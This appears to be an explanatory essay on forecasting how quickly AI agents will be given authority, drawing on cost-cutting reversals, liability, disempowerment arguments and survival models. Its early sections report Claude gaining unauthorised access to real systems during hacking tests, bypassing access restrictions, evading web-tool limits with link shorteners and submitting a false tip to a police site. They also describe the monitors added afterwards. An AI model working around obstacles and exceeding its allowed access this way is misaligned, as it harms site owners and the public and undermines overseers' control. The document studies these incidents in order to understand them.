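Klarna, a Swedish payments company, said in 2024 that its AI assistant did the work of 700 people. The following year its chief executive said that too much emphasis on cost had lowered quality, and the company began hiring so that customers could always reach a person. Also in 2025, the Commonwealth Bank of Australia reversed 45 job cuts that it had announced weeks earlier, after introducing a voice bot. A union had objected that calls were increasing. Reversing the cuts did not in itself take any authority away from the bot.

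Anthropic's summer suspension followed OpenAI's disclosure that its models had escaped from a sealed test environment. Anthropic searched its own records and found three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems. It later found a fourth, from January 2026, according to *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026). All four happened during tests of hacking ability, with the models' usual safeguards against hacking turned off. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but an outside partner had mistakenly connected the tests to the internet.

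The connection was only part of the problem. Anthropic provisionally concluded that the models had explained away signs that the systems were real and had been willing to do harm to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had also relied on a single layer of protection and, for most tests, had reviewed only a sample of the records afterwards. Before restarting the tests, it added stronger isolation, explicit instructions about what was off limits, and a monitor that can block an action and end the test.

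Human reviewers were not always more reliable than automated monitors. In training, they had dismissed some of the monitors' correct warnings as false alarms, which left flawed tasks in use for longer. There were also too many transcripts to search by hand for further incidents, so Anthropic scanned about 481 million of them and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the first scan flagged. Anthropic found no other incidents as serious.

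The October suspension covered less dramatic behaviour. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes Claude exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server and submitting a sensitive form on a real website. Claude also bypassed a restriction to reach data that required a fee or an access token, and used link shorteners to evade limits on its own web tool. Some of the websites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world effects minimal.

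In one case, on July 18, Claude Haiku 4.5 was assigned to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page, where the model submitted a form suggesting that it might have information about an unsolved murder. The website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it. The police learned of it only when Anthropic told them in October, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). Anthropic attributes most of these cases to "persistence", meaning that Claude works around an obstacle when it should stop.

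*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that the company responded by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Anthropic will not restore access until monitoring systems can effectively detect the behaviour, according to *Anthropic Halts Internet Access Amid AI Model Issues* (Newsradio 95 WXTK, 2026). Anthropic is also changing how it trains the models.

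The suspension applied to Anthropic's own evaluations but not to its customers' agents. On October 22, less than two weeks after publishing the report, the company announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps. The two decisions can be consistent, because auto mode has a classifier that checks each action, while the evaluations had lacked adequate monitoring. Restricting the evaluations was also less disruptive, because Anthropic could run many of them offline, while an agent that needs constant approval is slower and less useful to customers.

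## Forecasting how fast AI agents will be given authority

Anyone forecasting how fast AI agents will gain authority has to say which authority they mean. In October 2026, for example, agents gained authority in Anthropic's customer apps but not in its internal evaluations.

### Turning a vague question into a checkable one

Forecasters could ask whether, by the end of 2028, at least 30% of American online retailers with more than 100 employees will let an AI agent pay refunds above $50 without a person's approval, and whether most of those retailers will still allow it three years later. This is a better question than whether companies will "trust AI agents with important decisions by 2030", which nobody could score because two people might agree on every fact in 2030 and still disagree about the answer.

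This version specifies a field, a level of authority, a share, a date and how long the authority must last. Changing any of these can change the answer. A threshold of $5,000 would make "yes" much less likely than one of $50. Counting refunds instead of retailers could also change the answer, because the first retailers to use agents may handle few of the refunds.

Wheeler and colleagues found that people judge separately how much of the work an agent should do, how closely a person should stay involved and who should make the important decisions. A question about whether people "delegate" a task combines all three judgments. Such a question also needs to distinguish formal from real authority. If staff approve all of an agent's refunds without reading them, the agent is in effect deciding them, but a survey of official permissions would show that it has no authority.

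Forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people, depend heavily on how the question is worded. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reviews these forecasts for the RAND Corporation, an American research organisation. In a 2023 survey, the median AI researcher gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047. For the full automation of labour, which also requires somebody to put the machines to work, the median date was 2116. Both dates probably look too late now, but the 69-year gap shows how differently people answer questions about ability and use.

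A precise forecasting question can also measure the wrong thing. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give an example in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute. The forecasting site Metaculus had defined "human-machine intelligence parity" by performance on exam questions in mathematics, physics and computer science. Forecasters put the chance of reaching it by 2040 at 95%, but that is weak evidence about whether AI will replace professional workers.

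Sarma and colleagues also recommend conditional questions, because a policymaker can't tell from a 20% chance alone whether a new law would change it. For the refund example, a forecaster could estimate the share of retailers twice, once assuming that retailers must pay for their agents' mistakes and once assuming that they don't have to.

### The case for slow delegation

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to transform the economy over decades, as electricity did. They divide the process into four stages: the invention of AI methods, the development of useful products, the decision to adopt them, and their spread through society. A better model directly speeds up only the first stage. American factories had electricity for nearly 40 years before it showed up clearly in productivity figures, because the gains came only after owners redesigned their buildings and reorganised work around production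 lines.

They expect even slower change where mistakes are dangerous. They listed about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about people by predicting their future, and found that most still relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Complex models can fail in ways that testing doesn't catch. A tool from the medical software company Epic that predicted sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, seemed accurate in the company's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, so in the tests it was partly predicting sepsis from doctors' treatment of it.

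The Knight First Amendment Institute essay also predicts that businesses will keep control of AI because poorly controlled AI will make too many errors to be commercially worthwhile. Narayanan and Kapoor don't expect a person to approve every action. They think reviewers would end up approving actions without properly checking them, or the business would lose out to a less safe competitor. They prefer audits, monitoring, restricted access and automatic stops, and expect a growing share of human work to consist of controlling AI.

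"AI as Normal Technology" leaves the military out of its analysis and treats competition elsewhere as a minor concern. It argues that companies cut corners on safety when other people bear the consequences, and that regulation or liability can end this race by making companies bear them instead. Its example is driverless cars, where the cautious Waymo succeeded while Cruise lost its permits and Uber had to sell its self-driving unit.

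The older cases support this argument only where the institution bore the losses. Knight Capital paid for its own software's mistakes and tightened its controls. Under Robodebt and MiDAS, the losses fell on people who were wrongly accused, and both agencies continued for years with systems that would have made little sense if the agencies had borne all the losses themselves. Narayanan and Kapoor propose regulation and liability, which would address this, but a government agency may be slow to impose them on itself.

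Kapoor and Narayanan have since revised part of their view. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents* (2026), they concede that they were too confident AI companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at tasks such as hacking. They now want policymakers to make clear that AI companies are liable for what their agents do. They also note that the public reacted fiercely to incidents that did fairly little harm, which they take as a sign that society can respond before a disaster.

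Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi argue in *AI as Social Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that even AGI would not necessarily enable bureaucracies to do without humans.

### The case for fast delegation

Jan Kulveit and colleagues set out the best-known argument from competition in their 2025 paper on "gradual disempowerment". A company that replaces people with cheaper and faster AI can undercut one that doesn't, and governments face similar pressure from rival governments. Each step may be sensible for whoever takes it, but people as a whole could lose their influence over the economy and the state without ever choosing to give it up.

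David Duvenaud, one of Kulveit's co-authors, claimed in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that humanity could lose control of its future even if AI systems faithfully follow their operators' instructions. Researchers were still making the argument in October 2026, when one called the danger "a civilization-scale problem" in CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of* (2026).

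*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) points out that these scenarios all assume AI will keep progressing without interruption while people gradually lose power. Institutions have often restricted older algorithms and sometimes abandoned them, which gives some reason to question a smooth path. But a restriction slows the overall trend only if it also covers competitors or if they have the same reasons to stop.

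AI companies face the pressure in an especially strong form, because their product can do much of their own work. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) divides what they are handing over into three functions: doing research, reviewing the work of other agents, and deciding what to research and whether to proceed. It explains the pressure with Amdahl's law, a rule from computing. If a share *p* of a process becomes almost instant, then

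speed-up of the whole process = 1 ÷ (1 − p).

Suppose a research project takes 100 days, and people spend 20 of those days reviewing the work and making decisions. If agents do the other 80 days' work almost instantly, the project takes 20 days and is five times as fast. If agents then take over half of the human part, the project takes ten days and the speed doubles again. Automating those ten days at the start would have sped up the project by only about 11%, so each remaining human check causes a larger proportional delay as agents take over more of the other work.

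The calculation assumes that nothing else slows the project down. If an experiment has to run for 15 days, removing the human review saves much less time. The pressure is also weaker outside research. A retailer whose agent pays refunds in a second gains little by cutting that to half a second.

Staff may also delegate more than their employers want. In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), a worker weighs the value of a task to the organisation against the effort of doing it without AI. Suppose a report would be worth $100 to her employer if she wrote it and $90 if an agent did, but using the agent saves her effort that she values at $20. She uses the agent, and her employer is $10 worse off. The paper suggests that mistakes then accumulate, trust falls and staff informally limit AI to "safe" tasks. Fast delegation could therefore lead to later restriction. The paper also finds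 that human checks are most valuable when AI is almost good enough, which is often when organisations are deciding whether to adopt it.

Agents might make their own adoption easier. Sarma and colleagues describe the argument that highly capable systems could adapt to an organisation, learn on the job and solve the problems that normally delay new technology. For example, an agent might study a hospital's old record system, write the software to connect to it and prepare training for the staff, work that might otherwise take consultants a year. But it could not give itself a medical licence or settle who pays when it harms a patient. Better agents should therefore shorten technical delays far more than legal ones.

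### Where the two sides disagree

The slow and fast cases differ mainly over how quickly AI would transform the economy if it reached human level. Sarma and colleagues call this the "diffusion crux", one of three disagreements they identify among forecasters. Those who expect a fast transformation often point out that ChatGPT gained 100 million users within about two months. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, reply that it apparently took another year to reach 200 million, and that two months is too short for people to reorganise their work. They distinguish having access to a tool from using it seriously. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered "thinking" models, which work through a problem before answering, less than 1% of its users used them on any given day.

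These figures predate the agents of 2026, so they are better evidence of a delay than of how people use AI now. Narayanan and Kapoor also accept that instant access has removed one source of delay. Early internet users had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper, but people now have to decide whether to use each new AI capability as soon as they hear of it.

The available evidence may not settle the matter, because if AI has little visible effect on the economy at first, that would fit both slow adoption and the early stage of a rapid transformation. Sarma and colleagues think the question may stay open until much more capable systems exist and people can observe how they deal with the obstacles.

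Self-improving AI is another point of disagreement. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor argued that AI could not overcome outside obstacles, such as regulation, by improving its own design. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, a July talk, Narayanan (2026) defended their framework "unless and until" there is a break with the past, for example because AI automates AI research, but he did not expect any laboratory milestone to put everyone out of work suddenly. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) announced in November a research organisation that will, among other things, measure progress towards self-improvement. They still expect human and organisational change to limit the pace more than AI's capabilities do.

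Forecasters would disagree less if they separated the level of authority agents are given from the share of decisions agents make. A programmer can let an agent run unattended by changing one setting, as many already do, while a hospital may take years to start using the same agent. Over the next few years, agents will probably gain a lot of authority quickly in a few fields, while their share of all decisions grows much more slowly.

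### How far the older cases apply

Several reasons for adopting formulas apply almost unchanged to AI agents. Agents cost less per decision than staff, as scorecards did, and a retailer can't afford ten minutes of staff time on a $30 refund. Managers who used the vendor's recommended settings can defend themselves against blame much as officials who followed a published rule could. Firms still copy whatever saves their rivals money, and liability still determines who has a reason to be careful. If these similarities hold, agents will probably gain authority first over frequent, low-stakes, reversible decisions. They will probably keep it longest where their mistakes mostly hurt people who have no say in whether agents are used.

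Four differences make the older cases less reliable as a guide.

| Difference | Effect on granting authority | Effect on withdrawal |
|---|---|---|
| One general system works in many fields | A firm that uses an agent for email can add refunds by changing a setting. | The firm can change the setting back just as easily and need not announce it. |
| Individuals can delegate by themselves | No purchasing department or public consultation slows them down. | They can stop at any time, and nobody counts how many do. |
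| Capability changes within months | An agent that fails a firm's test in January may pass in June. | The firm may find that an update has introduced a new fault. |
| Many users share one model | Users can learn from one another's experience. | One fault can affect all of them at once. |

The skill files that Lee and colleagues analysed give some idea of how widely individuals delegate to agents. The original collection came from 195,841 GitHub accounts, and many of their owners presumably needed nobody's approval to set up an agent. Lee and colleagues also found that the occupations whose tasks most closely match these files differ sharply from those that earlier researchers considered most exposed to automation. Past automation is therefore a poor guide to which jobs will be the first in which people delegate to agents.

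The fourth difference changes how much reassurance a quiet period should give. Suppose 100 firms each use their own software, and each program has an independent 5% chance of a serious fault every year. On average, five firms a year will have a fault, and the chance of five years without any is practically zero. If all 100 firms instead use the same model, which has a 5% chance each year of a fault that affects everyone, the expected number of affected firms is still five a year. But there is a 77% chance of five years without a fault, and when one does occur, it affects all 100 firms. Five years without a fault would therefore be strong evidence that the separate programs were safe, but only weak evidence that the shared model was.

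Real firms would fall somewhere in between, because they give the same model different permissions. A retailer that caps its daily refunds may lose little from a fault that would bankrupt a retailer without a cap.

Forecasts of delegation also call for caution because how much authority people give to agents is at least partly a social effect, and social effects can be harder to predict than the technology. In 2021 Daniel Kokotajlo, who later helped write *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid AI progress, published predictions for the years up to 2026. According to Narayanan and Kapoor, his predictions about the technology were remarkably accurate, but those about its social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, as he later conceded.

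### An illustrative forecast

Suppose a forecaster considers 1,000 online retailers and expects 300 of them to let an agent pay refunds without approval by the end of 2028. To estimate how many will still allow it later, the forecaster needs a yearly withdrawal risk. If this risk is a constant *r*, then

share of grants that survive t years = (1 − r)^t.

| Years since the grant | Surviving at 5% yearly risk | Surviving at 15% yearly risk |
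|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 85% |
| 3 | 86% | 61% |
| 5 | 77% | 44% |
| 10 | 60% | 20% |

After ten years, about 180 of the 300 grants would survive at a 5% annual risk and about 60 at a 15% annual risk. The gap would look modest in the first year, so a forecaster who checks only early results could easily miss it.

The answer also depends on what counts as a withdrawal. Suppose that each year there is a 5% risk that the retailer abolishes the agent's authority and a 10% risk that it restricts it, for example by lowering the refund limit, for a total withdrawal risk of 15%. Suppose a restricted agent still has a 5% yearly risk of losing its authority altogether.

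| After ten years | Share of grants | Retailers out of 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Authority never reduced | 20% | About 60 |
| Authority restricted | 40% | About 120 |
| Authority abolished | 40% | About 120 |

Two forecasters who agree on what happened could report different survival rates. One could report 20% by counting only unrestricted grants, and the other 60% by including restricted ones. If each restriction halves the number of refunds an agent decides, 40% of the original authority remains. Suspensions complicate the count further. MCAS would count as withdrawn in 2019, but the 737 MAX was flying with a restricted version of it by the end of 2020.

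The recent withdrawals of authority at Klarna and Anthropic were all restrictions or suspensions, which is some reason to expect few abolitions. But the companies chose to publish these cases, and a small firm that quietly switched off its agent would not appear among them.

We can't tell from past data whether the yearly risk of withdrawal is closer to 5% or 15%, because few governments have kept a list of the systems they introduced. The five-year median among cancelled public systems doesn't help much either, because a median like this depends largely on the length of the period studied. If researchers look back over ten years at a group of systems that all started together, and calculate the median only for those withdrawn, a yearly risk of 5% would produce a median of a little over four years, and 15% a little over three.

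A constant risk of withdrawal is also unrealistic. Suppose half of the grants have a yearly risk of 25% and the other half 2%, which averages 13.5%. A constant risk of 13.5% would leave 23% of the grants after ten years, but the mixed group would have 44% left, because most of the risky ones are withdrawn early. Older algorithms may have followed a similar pattern, with weak systems failing quickly and others, such as credit scores, lasting for decades. For agents, a major update could bring back the high early risk.

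### What to watch

Forecasters can update these estimates as evidence arrives, though each of the most useful indicators has a weakness.

| Indicator | Agents are likely to gain or keep authority if | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Insurance terms | Insurers cover an agent's unapproved payments at an ordinary price | An exclusion may only mean that insurers lack data |
| Liability rulings | Courts make clear who pays, and firms can afford the cost | One ruling may apply only in one country or field |
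| Approval rates | Staff approve nearly everything and managers stop requiring approval | The agent may be making good requests |
| Human fallback staff | Firms dismiss the people who could take the work back | Firms may cut jobs for unrelated reasons |
| Incident reports | Serious incidents become rarer as use grows | Companies may have reported fewer of them |

A ruling that makes firms liable for their AI agents' mistakes could speed up delegation as well as slow it. A retailer that can't estimate its liability may wait, but once it knows it must pay for wrong refunds, it can set a limit and buy insurance.

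Removing the staff who could take over from an algorithm affects how an organization later withdraws the algorithm's authority more than whether it does so. Amsterdam could abolish Smart Check because it still had caseworkers who could screen applications. A retailer that has dismissed its refund team would find it easier to lower its AI agent's refund limit than to switch the agent off, so the agent's next serious mistake is more likely to lead to a restriction.

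Forecasters can also use changes in capability and adoption to tell when an old estimate is out of date. Sarma and colleagues suggest reconsidering slow forecasts if AI can complete software projects lasting several weeks by itself, or if it substantially automates more than half of AI research. The first may be close, since engineers already use agents to rewrite very large programs. Researchers can repeat Lee and colleagues' comparison of skill files with occupations as people publish more files, to see where delegation is spreading before it affects employment figures.

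Incident reports could be the most informative indicator, but only if somebody is required to publish them. On September 29, 2026, executives of leading American AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (Görgen, 2026), the commitment leaves audits to the companies' own boards and names no public authority to receive reports. Under that arrangement, a fall in published incidents could mean that agents had become safer or that companies had disclosed less.
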